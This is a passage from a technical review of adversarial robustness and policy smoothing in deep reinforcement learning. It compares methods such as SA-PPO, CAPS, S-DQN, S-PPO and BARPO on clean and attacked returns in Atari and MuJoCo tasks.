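$$V^\pi(s)\le V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)+\alpha\,\max_{s'}\max_{\hat s\in B(s')}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s'),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

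In this form, the theorem limits how far a smooth policy's clean return can exceed its attacked return. Both returns can still be low, so the theorem is no reason to expect a smoother policy to earn more on clean input.

The theorem is even weaker for DQN. When tested, a DQN agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the distance is 0 if that action stays the same and 1 if it changes. If a disturbance can change the action in even one state, the bound equals $\alpha$ and guarantees nothing.

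### Evidence that standard policies are not smooth

Attacks provide good evidence that standard DQN policies are not smooth. When Oikarinen and colleagues attacked standard DQN agents with a budget of 1/255, the agents lost every point in Pong, scored 0 in Freeway and RoadRunner, and scored only 29.5 in BankHeist. To do this, such small changes must have altered the agents' actions in many states.

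The standard agents' action certification rate was also zero in all four games, but this is much weaker evidence, because the bounds used to compute it are often loose for networks not trained to tighten them. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of SA-DQN using attacks instead of bounds. It also had a certification rate of zero in every game, but it still scored a perfect 21 in Pong and 1,006 in BankHeist under attack.

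Standard agents trained with A3C did not collapse under the smallest attack. At a budget of 1/255, Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agents scored 1,102.5 in BankHeist, compared with 1,109 undisturbed, and still won every point in Pong. In a stricter test based on bounds, the same agents scored 0.5 in BankHeist and −21 in Pong. A larger attack, with a budget of 5/255, cut the BankHeist score to 115. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the A3C agents withstood the smallest attack. Their network had max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch, discarding many small changes. Their training was also more random, which may have trained them to cope with an occasional wrong action. The smoothness of a standard policy therefore depends on the network, the training algorithm and the game.

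In robot tasks, random and chosen disturbances have very different effects. The table gives the scores of Zhang and colleagues' standard PPO agents. Random noise and the attacks had the same budget.

| Task | Undisturbed | Random noise | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

The strongest attacks cut the reward by 77 to 83 per cent. Random noise cut it by 8 per cent in Hopper and 3 per cent in Walker2d, each a drop of about two standard errors, while the Humanoid score rose. These policies react strongly to a few carefully chosen disturbances but only slightly to most others.

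### Why rare disturbances might matter on clean input

An agent can be much more sensitive to attacks than to random noise. Suppose the difference between two actions' estimated values depends equally on each of $n$ pixels, with weight $w$. An attacker can move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which shifts the difference by $\epsilon wn$. If each pixel instead moves by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is $\epsilon w\sqrt{n/3}$. The attack therefore shifts the difference $\sqrt{3n}$ times as much as the noise typically does, or about 145 times as much for a screen of 84 by 84 pixels.

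An agent could choose the right action on every screen the game shows and the wrong one on slightly altered copies of those screens. It would score perfectly in the undisturbed game, where screens are not selected to mislead it, and very badly under attack. A low score under attack therefore does not measure how many mistakes the agent makes when nothing attacks it.

The smoothness argument needs some further connection between a policy's sensitivity to small input changes and the mistakes it makes when nothing attacks it. The most likely connection is a common cause. A network that has fitted accidents of its training data may have an irregular output, which makes it easy to attack and also leads it to choose badly in states it has not seen before. This could matter more for robots, whose joint angles and speeds hardly ever repeat exactly, than for Atari games, where similar screens recur.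 But if overfitting causes both problems, penalizing sensitivity will not necessarily fix the mistakes.

Researchers could test directly whether smoothing a policy raises its return. They could find clean states where a standard agent's action differs from the one it would take at most nearby observations, make it take the more common action once, and then let it continue as usual. If the smoothness argument is right, the return should rise on average. Comparing final scores cannot isolate this effect, because robust training changes many other things about the agent.

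The penalty may also fail to make an agent less sensitive in general. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) compared adversarially trained agents with standard ones under natural changes to their observations, rather than worst-case changes within a small budget. The adversarially trained agents were less robust across a wide range of settings. An agent can evidently be smooth within the budget and still react to other irrelevant differences.

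### A vote among five neighbouring states

If a standard agent does make scattered mistakes on clean input, whether smoothing helps depends on how often neighbouring states need different actions. In a simple example, states lie in a long row and each needs one of two actions. In each state, the agent independently prefers the wrong action with probability 0.2. Smoothing replaces the agent's preference in each state with the majority preference among that state and the two states on either side.

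Where all five states need the same action, the vote fails only if at least three of them are wrong:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+5(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx0.058 .$$

The error rate falls from 20 per cent to 5.8 per cent. Now take a state right beside a switch, where two of the five need the other action. Those two usually vote against the action that this state needs, and support it only by mistake. The chance that the vote comes out right is

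$$0.64\times0.512+0.32\times0.896+0.04\times0.992\approx0.654 .$$

The first number in each product is the probability that neither, one or both of those two states vote for the needed action, and the second is the probability that the other three supply the rest of the majority. The error rate is now 34.6 per cent, much higher than without a vote. It is 15.0 per cent for a state one place further from the switch, where only one of the five needs the other action.

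If the required action switches after every $L$ states, with $L$ at least 4, the average error rate after voting is about $0.058+0.76/L$. Voting reduces the number of mistakes when $L$ is 6 or more. With $L=20$, the error rate falls to 9.6 per cent, less than half the rate without voting.

But fewer mistakes do not always mean more reward. Suppose a mistake loses 10 points in the two states beside a switch and 1 point elsewhere. Over a run of 20 states, the agent loses an average of 7.6 points without voting and 8.1 with it, even though voting removes more than half of the mistakes. Voting does better if the values of the two actions change gradually along the row, because they are then nearly equal around the switch and mistakes there lose very little. Smoothing does most harm where the right action changes abruptly and the wrong one loses many points.

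The example also assumes that mistakes in neighbouring states are independent, which is unlikely for a neural network because the same weights produce all its choices. Correlation between mistakes reduces both the benefit and the harm of voting. If the five states are always right or wrong together, voting leaves the error rate at 20 per cent everywhere. If they are right or wrong together half the time and independent otherwise, voting reduces the error rate to 12.9 per cent away from a switch and raises it to 27.3 per cent beside one.

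A smoothness penalty also differs from a vote in that it rewards agreement whether or not the shared action is right. SA-DQN's penalty favors keeping whichever action the network currently prefers, which Zhang and colleagues compare to treating that action as the "correct" label in classification. If the preference is wrong, the penalty helps preserve the mistake until the ordinary loss corrects it. Averaging value estimates over noisy observations also has a drawback. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *CROP* that more noise makes the estimates smoother but narrows the best action's lead over the next best.

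The size of the budget also limits how much the agent can pool experience from neighbouring states. When the ball moves in Pong, some pixels change by far more than the budget of 1/255. The penalty therefore compares each screen only with altered copies that never appear in the game, so it does not directly pool experience from different moments of play. In robot tasks, two states that really occur may differ by no more than the budget, but only if every sensor reading is close enough. That should be rarest in Humanoid, which has 376 readings, yet SA-PPO's gain was clearest there. Simple pooling of experience across neighbouring states therefore seems an unlikely explanation for that gain.

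### Neighbouring states that need different actions

The three-state toy example in Zhang and colleagues' paper is an extreme case in which smoothness lowers the return. In each state the agent can stay or move on, and moving takes it from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one. The returns below are for $\gamma=0.99$.

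| Policy | Clean return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 | Effect of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | All returns fall to 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | None |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | None |

The best clean policy has to act differently in state 1 than in the other two states. A perfectly smooth policy must stay with the same probability $p$ in all three. If the agent is equally likely to start in each state, it remains equally likely to be in each at every later step. It then earns an average of $(1+p)/3$ per step, for a return of $100(1+p)/3$. This return is highest when the agent always stays, where it reaches 66.7. A perfectly smooth policy therefore earns at least a third less than the best clean policy, however well the agent learns.

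Smoothness lowers the reward here because the budget is large enough to confuse states that need different actions. With a smaller budget that kept state 1 distinct from the others, the best policy could be perfectly smooth within the budget and still earn 100. The same kind of penalty could therefore be harmless in Pong at 1/255 but lower the score in a task with a larger budget.

Continuous movements create a further difficulty. A robot walking towards a post, for example, can pass it on either side. It should turn left if it is slightly left of centre and right if it is slightly right of centre. If its policy changes gradually between these turns, then somewhere near the centre the robot must walk straight into the post, although either turn would have avoided it. SA-PPO's penalty acts on the average movement, so it discourages the abrupt change that this task needs.

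In reply to the reviewer who worried about sharp changes, Zhang and colleagues agreed that one can construct an environment in which every nearby state needs a vastly different action. They compared it to learning the parity function, which indicates whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so no correct classifier can be robust to such a change. But they thought it reasonable to assume that a preference for smoothness is valid and helpful for most realistic problems.

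That reply is a judgement about which tasks are typical, and the scores only partly support it. The Humanoid results fit it well, but SA-PPO's large drops in score on HalfCheetah may not.

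## Experiments that smooth the policy directly

Some researchers have trained agents to act more smoothly, mainly for reasons other than resisting attacks, and others have smoothed agents after training. These experiments test the smoothness explanation more directly than comparisons of robust and standard agents do, because they change smoothness itself. They give little support to the idea that smoother policies generally earn more reward. Smoothing an agent after training usually lowered its clean reward. Smoothing during training raised clean reward by 42 per cent in Humanoid but lowered it in Ant and HalfCheetah. One penalty made control smoother in all 16 comparisons but raised the average reward in only seven.

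### The SR²L penalties

Shen and colleagues named their method SR²L, for smooth regularized reinforcement learning, and added it to DDPG and to TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. Their TRPO agents have the same spread of movements for every joint, so the penalty is SA-PPO's multiplied by a constant.

For DDPG they tried two versions. One penalises the squared change in the agent's action between nearby observations. The other penalises the squared change in an action's estimated value, $\big(Q(s,a)-Q(\tilde s,a)\big)^2$, where $\tilde s$ is the nearby observation that changes the estimate most. DDPG trains its policy to maximise these estimates, so smoother estimates should make the policy smoother too.

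Shen and colleagues trained ten agents by each method for 500,000 steps per task. With the penalty, TRPO's average clean reward was higher in Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and DDPG's gains were similar. They also ranked the ten agents from worst to best. In Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the penalty raised the scores of TRPO's worst agents and left the best about the same. In Walker2d and Ant, it raised the scores of the best agents considerably.

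The HalfCheetah gain is surprising, because nearly the same penalty cut SA-PPO's clean reward there by about half. The perturbation budget may explain the difference, since SA-PPO's was 0.15, while Shen and colleagues searched for a good value between 0.00001 and 0.1. Their agents also trained for only 500,000 steps, a quarter of the usual number for SA-PPO agents, so a higher score may reflect faster learning rather than a better final policy.

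Tuning may have exaggerated the gains. Shen and colleagues tuned the budget and the penalty's weight but left all other settings at the software's defaults, so the standard agents got no tuning. If the penalty did nothing and they picked the best of 25 settings by the average of ten runs, that average would still exceed the true mean by about 0.6 of the standard deviation between runs.

### CAPS and a measure of smooth control

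Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, objected that Shen and colleagues had shown higher rewards and better tolerance of noise but had not measured whether their policies were smoother. Shen and colleagues do have indirect evidence of smoothness, because their agents' rewards in Swimmer and HalfCheetah fell more slowly than standard agents' as disturbances grew. But an agent can also keep its reward when its actions change, if the new actions happen to do little harm.

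Mysore and colleagues wanted to stop controllers from making rapid, jerky corrections, which waste power and wear out motors. Their method, CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the training objective:

$$\lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\|_2+\lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|_2 .$$

The temporal penalty in CAPS, weighted by $\lambda_T$, discourages changes in action from one step to the next. The spatial penalty, weighted by $\lambda_S$, discourages differences between the actions chosen at the true observation $s_t$ and at a disturbed copy $\bar s_t$. CAPS disturbs the copy randomly, whereas SR²L searches for the worst nearby observation.

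To measure smoothness, they split an agent's control signal into waves of different frequencies and computed

$$Sm=\frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i f_i ,$$

where $M_i$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $f_i$ and $f_s$ is the number of measurements per second. Lower values mean smoother control. A constant signal scores zero, and rapid switching scores high. An agent can also lower its score by making all its movements smaller.

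In one simple task, an agent sees its distance from a target and chooses how far to move, so the best action is to move exactly that distance. Standard agents instead moved jerkily, pushing hard one way or the other, overshooting the target and swinging back. Mysore and colleagues suspected that agents learned this habit early in training and then could not unlearn it. Agents trained with CAPS came much closer to the ideal policy.

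On standard benchmarks, the effect on reward was mixed. Mysore and colleagues trained 11 agents for each combination of task and algorithm. They used DDPG, PPO, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience like DDPG but keeps its actions partly random. The table covers Ant and Pendulum. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and all scores are negative. The $Sm$ values are multiplied by 1,000, and the standard errors are calculated assuming that the reported spreads are standard deviations across agents.

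| Task and algorithm | Standard reward | Reward with CAPS | Difference in standard errors | Standard $Sm$ | $Sm$ with CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, DDPG | −146 | −188 | −5.7 | 47.6 | 7.1 |
| Pendulum, SAC | −140 | −166 | −6.9 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | −153 | −173 | −4.1 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −669 | −590 | +0.4 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| Ant, DDPG | 225 | 253 | +0.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
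| Ant, SAC | 3,366 | 4,209 | +1.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Ant, TD3 | 3,088 | 3,872 | +1.8 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Ant, PPO | 3,735 | 4,257 | +1.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 |

The three clear differences are all losses in Pendulum. Mysore and colleagues attribute these losses to smoother agents taking longer to reach the goal. In Reacher and a spacecraft-landing task, six of the eight averages fell, but none of the differences reached two standard errors.

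All four algorithms improved in Ant. No single gain is convincing, but the combined gain is about 2.5 standard errors if the comparisons are independent. Some of it may come from tuning, because Mysore and colleagues chose the penalty weights separately for each algorithm and task.

The reward gains in Ant also do not match the gains in smoothness. SAC's control became only 6 per cent smoother and its reward rose by 25 per cent, while PPO's control became 74 per cent smoother and its reward rose by 14 per cent. If smoother control caused the extra reward, we would expect PPO to gain more than SAC, unless standard PPO had less room to improve.

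Mysore and colleagues also used PPO to train agents to control a quadrotor drone, ten for each version of the penalty. In simulation, the average error in following the pilot's commands was 16.7 degrees per second with the spatial penalty alone, 11.4 with the temporal penalty alone and 9.3 with both. The spatial penalty, which most resembles SA-PPO's, gave the least accurate control when used alone.

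In real flights, the smoother CAPS agents drew an average of 4.9 amps, compared with 22.9 for the best agent from an earlier project. The earlier agent followed the pilot's commands more accurately, with an error of 5.2 compared with 9.3 for CAPS. A smooth policy can therefore be the better choice in practice and still score lower, if the score leaves out power and wear.

### Adding noise to a finished agent's observations

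Penalties change the whole course of training. Randomized smoothing can instead make a finished agent smoother without changing its weights, so any difference in clean reward must come from the smoothing. In CROP, Wu and colleagues replaced a DQN agent's value estimates with their average over many noisy copies of the screen:

$$\widetilde Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[Q(s+\delta,a)\big].$$

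If the original estimates lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, the averaged estimates can change by at most $\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{2/\pi}$ per unit of change in the screen. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ therefore halves this limit.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, used one noisy copy per step and no averaging. They proved that if the noisy agent succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker whose disturbances over the whole episode have total size $B$ cannot push that probability below

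$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if an agent wins 90 per cent of its games and $B=\sigma$, it will still win at least 61 per cent under attack. With twice the noise the guarantee rises to 78 per cent, but only if the agent still wins 90 per cent of its unattacked games. More noise strengthens the guarantee only while the agent can play well in spite of it.

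How much noise an agent can tolerate depends on the game and on how the agent was trained. Wu and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1. In Pong, a $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all their agents. In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN agents kept their clean scores even at $\sigma=4$, four times the full brightness range, while standard agents tolerated much less.

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, got a different result in Freeway, where with $\sigma=0.1$ the RADIAL-DQN agent's score fell from 32.6 to 22.2 and the SA-DQN agent's from 30.0 to 22.2. The standard and WocaR-DQN agents also scored 22.2, with the same standard deviation, so all four agents were very likely making the same moves, such as always walking forward. Test conditions may explain part of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues, who averaged 10,000 noisy copies at each step and ended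 their episodes after 500 steps.

Sun and colleagues saw large losses in other games too. Smoothing lowered the standard agents' scores from a perfect 21 to −20.8 in Pong and from 48,320 to 29,640 in RoadRunner. The noise had a $\sigma$ of 0.1, about 25 times the disturbance of 1/255 that robust training usually guards against, so these results do not rule out a benefit from averaging over a much smaller neighbourhood.

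### S-DQN and its denoiser

Sun and colleagues' own method for DQN, S-DQN, recovers almost all of the lost reward. It places a second network, a denoiser, in front of a finished DQN agent. The denoiser $D$ receives the noisy screen and tries to restore the clean one. Its training loss is a weighted sum of the remaining difference between the two screens and a version of the Bellman error,

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(D(s+\delta),a).$$

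The DQN agent's weights stay fixed. During a test, several noisy copies of the screen pass through the denoiser, the agent chooses an action for each copy, and it takes the action it chose most often. The table gives clean scores, with standard deviations for RoadRunner.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21.0 | 34.0 | 48,320 ± 5,989 |
| Standard DQN, smoothed afterwards | −20.8 | 22.2 | 29,640 ± 5,271 |
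| S-DQN | 20.4 | 34.0 | 47,480 ± 8,807 |
| S-DQN without the denoiser | −21.0 | 0.0 | 960 ± 0 |

S-DQN scored high in RoadRunner, but 840 points below the standard agent. If Sun and colleagues averaged five games, as they did under attack, the gap is about 0.2 standard errors. S-DQN did not beat the standard agent in Pong or Freeway either. Changing the noise level did not alter this conclusion. In RoadRunner, S-DQN scored 45,180 at $\sigma=0.01$, 39,200 at 0.1 and 16,860 at 0.15.

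Extra training does not seem to explain S-DQN's recovery. It trained for 300,000 more frames, but without the denoiser the agents failed in all three games. Learning from noisy screens may take longer than 300,000 frames. Kumar and colleagues trained DQN agents with noise for 10 million steps, and in a one-round version of Pong those agents' guaranteed reward was higher than an undefended agent's reward under an actual attack.

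The denoiser also makes S-DQN a poor test of whether smoothness raises reward. If it restored every screen perfectly, all the votes would go to the standard agent's usual action and the clean score would not change. With a good denoiser, S-DQN should therefore have about the same clean score as standard DQN, and it did. S-DQN does show that an agent can become much more robust with little change in clean reward. Under an attack with a budget of 0.01, it won every point in Pong, while the standard agent lost every point.

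In the same tests, the robust agents SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN at best matched the standard agent in each of the three games. SA-DQN scored 1,640 points less than the standard agent in RoadRunner, although it had scored higher than the standard agent in Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison.

### PPO agents trained with smoothing

Sun and colleagues' method for PPO, S-PPO, runs the policy network on many noisy copies of an observation and takes the median output for each joint, without a denoiser. It does this while the agent gathers experience, while the network updates and during tests, so PPO improves the smoothed policy itself.

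Sun and colleagues applied smoothing to standard PPO and to five robust versions. One of these, ATLA-PPO, is Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method of training against a learned attacker. In a variant, PA-ATLA-PPO, the attacker chooses how to change the agent's action, and a gradient step then searches for an observation that causes that change. Sun and colleagues trained 15 agents with each method and reported the one with median performance across clean and attacked tests. The table gives clean rewards as a fraction of the highest score in each task, averaged over Walker2d and Hopper.

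| Training method | No smoothing | Smoothed after training | Smoothed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.870 | 0.783 | 0.929 |
| SA-PPO | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.840 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 0.658 | 0.617 | 0.709 |
| WocaR-PPO | 0.895 | 0.869 | 0.745 |
| ATLA-PPO | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.989 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 0.720 | 0.601 | 0.935 |

Without smoothing, four of the five robust methods score below standard PPO. RADIAL-PPO scores lowest, with a Walker2d reward of 2,221, compared with 5,252 in its original test. The exception, WocaR-PPO, scores slightly above standard PPO because it does better in Hopper. Since each figure represents 15 training runs, these results are better evidence about typical agents than the earlier comparisons of one agent per method.

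Smoothing after training lowered the clean reward in five of the six rows. The exception, ATLA-PPO, gained 16 per cent in Walker2d and lost 8 per cent in Hopper. Smoothing during training raised the clean reward in five rows and lowered it only for WocaR-PPO.

For standard PPO, smoothing during training raised the median reward from 4,301 to 4,552 in Walker2d (6 per cent) and from 3,321 to 3,583 in Hopper (8 per cent). These gains are modest, and two medians of 15 runs each must differ by about 0.9 of the standard deviation between runs to stand out clearly from chance.

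The results in three other tasks are more informative.

| Task | Standard PPO | Smoothed after training | S-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4,913 | 4,875 | 6,956 |
| Ant | 6,141 | 6,106 | 5,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,371 | 5,272 | 5,140 |

S-PPO gained 42 per cent in Humanoid and lost 8 per cent in Ant and 4 per cent in HalfCheetah. SA-PPO, which uses a penalty instead of noise, also gained in Humanoid and lost in the other two. Two different ways of training a smoother policy helped in Humanoid, so SA-PPO's gain there is less likely to have depended on some detail of its penalty.

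The middle column is evidence against the simplest form of the smoothness argument. If the standard Humanoid agent scored poorly because it reacted wrongly to small differences between observations, averaging over nearby observations should have corrected some of those mistakes. Instead, its reward fell by 38 points. The 2,043 points that S-PPO gained must have come mostly from learning a different policy.

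Sun and colleagues also measured how smooth the trained agents were. Their metric, action divergence, is the width of the range that the smoothed action is guaranteed to stay within, divided by twice the size of the disturbance. Lower values mean smoother policies. All the agents in the next table were trained with smoothing.

| Base method | Walker2d divergence | Walker2d reward | Hopper divergence | Hopper reward |
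|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 1.4 | 4,566 | 0.7 | 2,894 |
| WocaR-PPO | 1.1 | 4,363 | 0.8 | 2,335 |
| Standard PPO | 2.9 | 4,552 | 1.6 | 3,583 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 8.7 | 2,117 | 2.3 | 3,756 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 3.9 | 4,407 | 8.4 | 3,737 |
| ATLA-PPO | 4.2 | 4,897 | 9.0 | 3,770 |

In Hopper, the least smooth agent earned the most reward and the two smoothest earned the least. Walker2d shows no clear pattern. RADIAL-PPO had the highest divergence and by far the lowest reward, but ATLA-PPO had the second-highest divergence and the highest reward. The six methods also differ in other ways, so these figures cannot show that smoothness lowers reward, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a smoother policy generally earns more.

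More noise lowered S-PPO's clean reward in Walker2d and raised it in Hopper. As $\sigma$ increased from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, the reward went from 4,798 to 4,552 to 4,207 in Walker2d and from 3,392 to 3,583 to 3,642 in Hopper. At the highest noise level, the Walker2d agent scored slightly less than standard PPO.

### Why the timing of smoothing matters

An agent that has finished standard training has never had to act on heavily noisy observations, so it may make consistent errors on them, which averaging does not remove. Suppose smoothing takes the network's majority choice over 101 noisy copies of a screen. If the network picks the right action on 60 per cent of noisy copies, the majority choice is right about 98 per cent of the time, but at 40 per cent it is right only about 2 per cent of the time, even if the network would have chosen correctly on the clean screen. This could explain why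 smoothing turned a perfect Pong agent into one that lost almost every point.

An agent that trains with the noise gets less reward when it responds badly to noisy observations, so it can learn to respond better. Sun and colleagues describe Kumar and colleagues' method as smoothing only at test time, but Kumar and colleagues also added noise during training. The agents that scored poorly in Sun and colleagues' tests were smoothed only after training, so their scores are weak evidence of how agents trained as Kumar and colleagues proposed would perform.

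After training, S-PPO seems to need hardly any averaging. The Walker2d agent earned 4,552 with 100 noisy copies per step and 4,654 with a single noisy copy, which leaves nothing to average. Its high clean reward must therefore come from what the network learned, not from taking a median at each step. Testing the same agent without noise would show whether it needs the noise at all.

Mysore and colleagues had a similar problem when they smoothed a trained controller's output with filters, which blend each new command with earlier ones. In their simple target-following task, some filters made the controller overshoot and oscillate, and one made it lose control completely. The network had been trained with an immediate response to its commands, and the filter changed that response. Their preliminary tests suggest that agents trained with filters can also fail to learn unless they receive a history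 of recent states, because the effect of a filtered command depends on earlier commands that the agent cannot otherwise observe.

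## How robust training changes the search for a good policy

Two training objectives can have the same best policy and still produce very different agents, because training often ends with a policy that is not the best. Li and colleagues assume in their theory that no permitted disturbance changes the best action, so the best policy without attacks is also the best policy under attack. Yet full adversarial training cut clean return, the score without attacks, by a third in one robot task and by almost nine-tenths in another. Milder robust methods reduced it much less, and in Humanoid they raised it by 21 to 27 per cent.

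### Where policy-gradient training stops

PPO and similar methods change the network's weights $\theta$ in small steps that should raise the expected return $V(\theta)$. They stop improving near a stationary point, which Li and colleagues define by

$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta)=0,\qquad \nabla^2_\theta V(\theta)\preceq 0 .$$

Training can reach a point where the slope of the return is zero and the return does not curve upwards in any direction. Small changes to the weights then bring little or no improvement, although a much better policy may exist further away.

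Li and colleagues prove that full adversarial training approaches stationary points of the attacked return. Over $K$ updates, the average squared slope is at most the sum of a term proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ and a term that depends on how inaccurately the attacker solves its own problem. Standard training approaches stationary points of the clean return at the same rate. The proof assumes that slopes change smoothly and that the attacker's problem is bowl-shaped near its solution. The theorem does not guarantee a good policy even when these assumptions hold, and Li and colleagues concede that such assumptions may not strictly hold for deep networks.

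### Clean returns after full adversarial training

Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method in each task and reported the median agent. Full adversarial training reduced clean return by 32 per cent in Hopper (from 3,081 to 2,101), 55 per cent in Walker2d (from 4,662 to 2,095), 72 per cent in HalfCheetah (from 5,048 to 1,412), 68 per cent in Ant (from 5,381 to 1,709) and 89 per cent in Humanoid (from 5,227 to 551).

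The agents did become more robust. In HalfCheetah, the lowest return under six kinds of attack rose from −213 to 1,079, and in Ant it rose from −3,107 to 1,648.

Li and colleagues attribute the low clean returns to how the strongest attack reshapes the landscape (the return as a function of the policy's weights). An attack barely lowers the return of a robust policy but greatly lowers that of a fragile one. If the path from a poor robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, the attack makes returns along that path so low that training gets stuck at the poor policy.

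### A two-state example

They illustrate this with a task that has two states, two actions and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$. In state 1, the reward is −0.45 for action A and −0.1 for action B. In state 2, either action gives a reward of 0.5. Action A moves the agent from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.3 and keeps it in state 2 with probability 0.8. Action B leads to state 1 with probability 0.99 from either state. Action A is the better choice in state 1, despite its lower immediate reward, because the agent then spends more time in state 2. The attacker can show the agent either state in place of the other, and each episode is equally likely to start in either state.

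| Policy | Clean return | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| A in both states | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| B in state 1, A in state 2 | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| B in both states | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | −2.09 | −2.09 |

Suppose an agent starts by choosing B in both states. Standard training can first make A more likely in state 2, which steadily raises the return to 0.22, and then in state 1, which raises it to 1.03. This route fails under attack because the halfway policy behaves differently in the two states, so an attacker can turn it into the worst policy in the table by swapping them.

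The agent could avoid this by making A equally likely in both states. But its return would then fall to about −0.94 when the probability of A is about a third, and would recover to −0.65 only when the probability reached about 0.63. On every gradual route from always choosing B to always choosing A, the return falls to about −0.94 or lower. Always choosing B is therefore a peak of the attacked return but not of the clean return. Li and colleagues report that about a third of starting policies in a simple task like this end at the low-scoring peak.

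The example proves that the strongest attack can create such traps, but Li and colleagues constructed it for that purpose, so it doesn't show whether robot tasks contain similar ones. The best evidence on that question comes from their own alternative method.

### How BARPO works

The method, BARPO, belongs to a general framework in which the attacker can pursue any goal. If the attacker leaves observations alone, the framework reduces to standard training. If the attacker minimises return, it becomes full adversarial training. BARPO's attacker instead looks for the observation that most changes the agent's behaviour, whether or not the change does harm. Each round of training has four steps:

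1. The agent acts on clean observations for 2,048 steps, and PPO estimates advantages as usual.
2. For each state $s$, SA-PPO's noisy gradient search (SGLD) looks within the budget for the observation $\hat s$ that most changes the agent's distribution over movements.
3. The update applies PPO's objective at $\hat s$, replacing the usual probability ratio with $\pi_\theta(a|\hat s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$. This makes good actions more likely at the disturbed observation and bad ones less likely.
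4. The update adds PPO's ordinary objective on clean observations. The disturbed part has a weight $\kappa$ of 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

BARPO and SA-PPO increase the perturbation budget on the same schedule. SA-PPO penalises the change in behaviour itself, whereas BARPO accounts for whether the agent's actions at a given observation are good.

In Li and colleagues' pseudocode, full adversarial training differs at step 2, where it searches for the observation that most lowers PPO's objective. It too gathers experience on clean observations, and it applies the attack only during the update. If it also includes the ordinary objective from step 4, it closely resembles RADIAL-PPO, except that it uses a search instead of mathematical bounds.

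### BARPO's returns compared with standard training

The table gives clean returns. "Mixed" means that training also included PPO's ordinary objective.

| Task | Standard PPO | Full adversarial | Full adversarial, mixed | BARPO, disturbed part only | BARPO, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 3,699 | 3,675 | 3,684 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 4,206 | 4,287 | 4,732 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | 4,997 | 3,619 | 4,837 |
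| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | 5,390 | 3,647 | 5,024 |
| Humanoid | 5,227 | 551 | 6,035 | 6,177 | 6,615 |

BARPO beats full adversarial training by a wide margin in every task. Against standard PPO, it gains 20 per cent in Hopper and 27 per cent in Humanoid but loses 4 per cent in HalfCheetah and 7 per cent in Ant. Its 70-point lead in Walker2d is weak evidence of an improvement, because BARPO's clean return there ranged from 4,401 to 4,733 in another test where Li and colleagues changed only the number of search steps. The Hopper gain depends on the standard agent chosen for comparison. Against Sun and colleagues' median standard agent, which scored 3,321, BARPO's lead would fall to 11 per cent.

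The returns under attack help explain why full adversarial training failed. When trained on only the disturbed part of its objective, BARPO had a higher worst return over the six attacks than full adversarial training in all four tasks where Li and colleagues ran them. It scored 3,337 against 1,079 in HalfCheetah, and 3,473 against 1,270 in Walker2d. Full adversarial training therefore missed policies that were much better at what it was trying to maximise. The six attacks are not exactly the strongest possible, but gaps this large suggest that much of the lost clean return came from a failed search and was not a necessary consequence of robustness.

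Training can easily avoid this failure. Adding PPO's ordinary objective to full adversarial training brought clean return back to within 1 per cent of standard PPO in HalfCheetah and Ant. This mixture scored slightly higher than mixed BARPO in Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. A strong attack does not ruin clean performance if part of the update still follows the clean return. BARPO's main advantage over the mixture is robustness. In HalfCheetah, its worst return under attack was 3,181, compared with 1,086 for the mixture.

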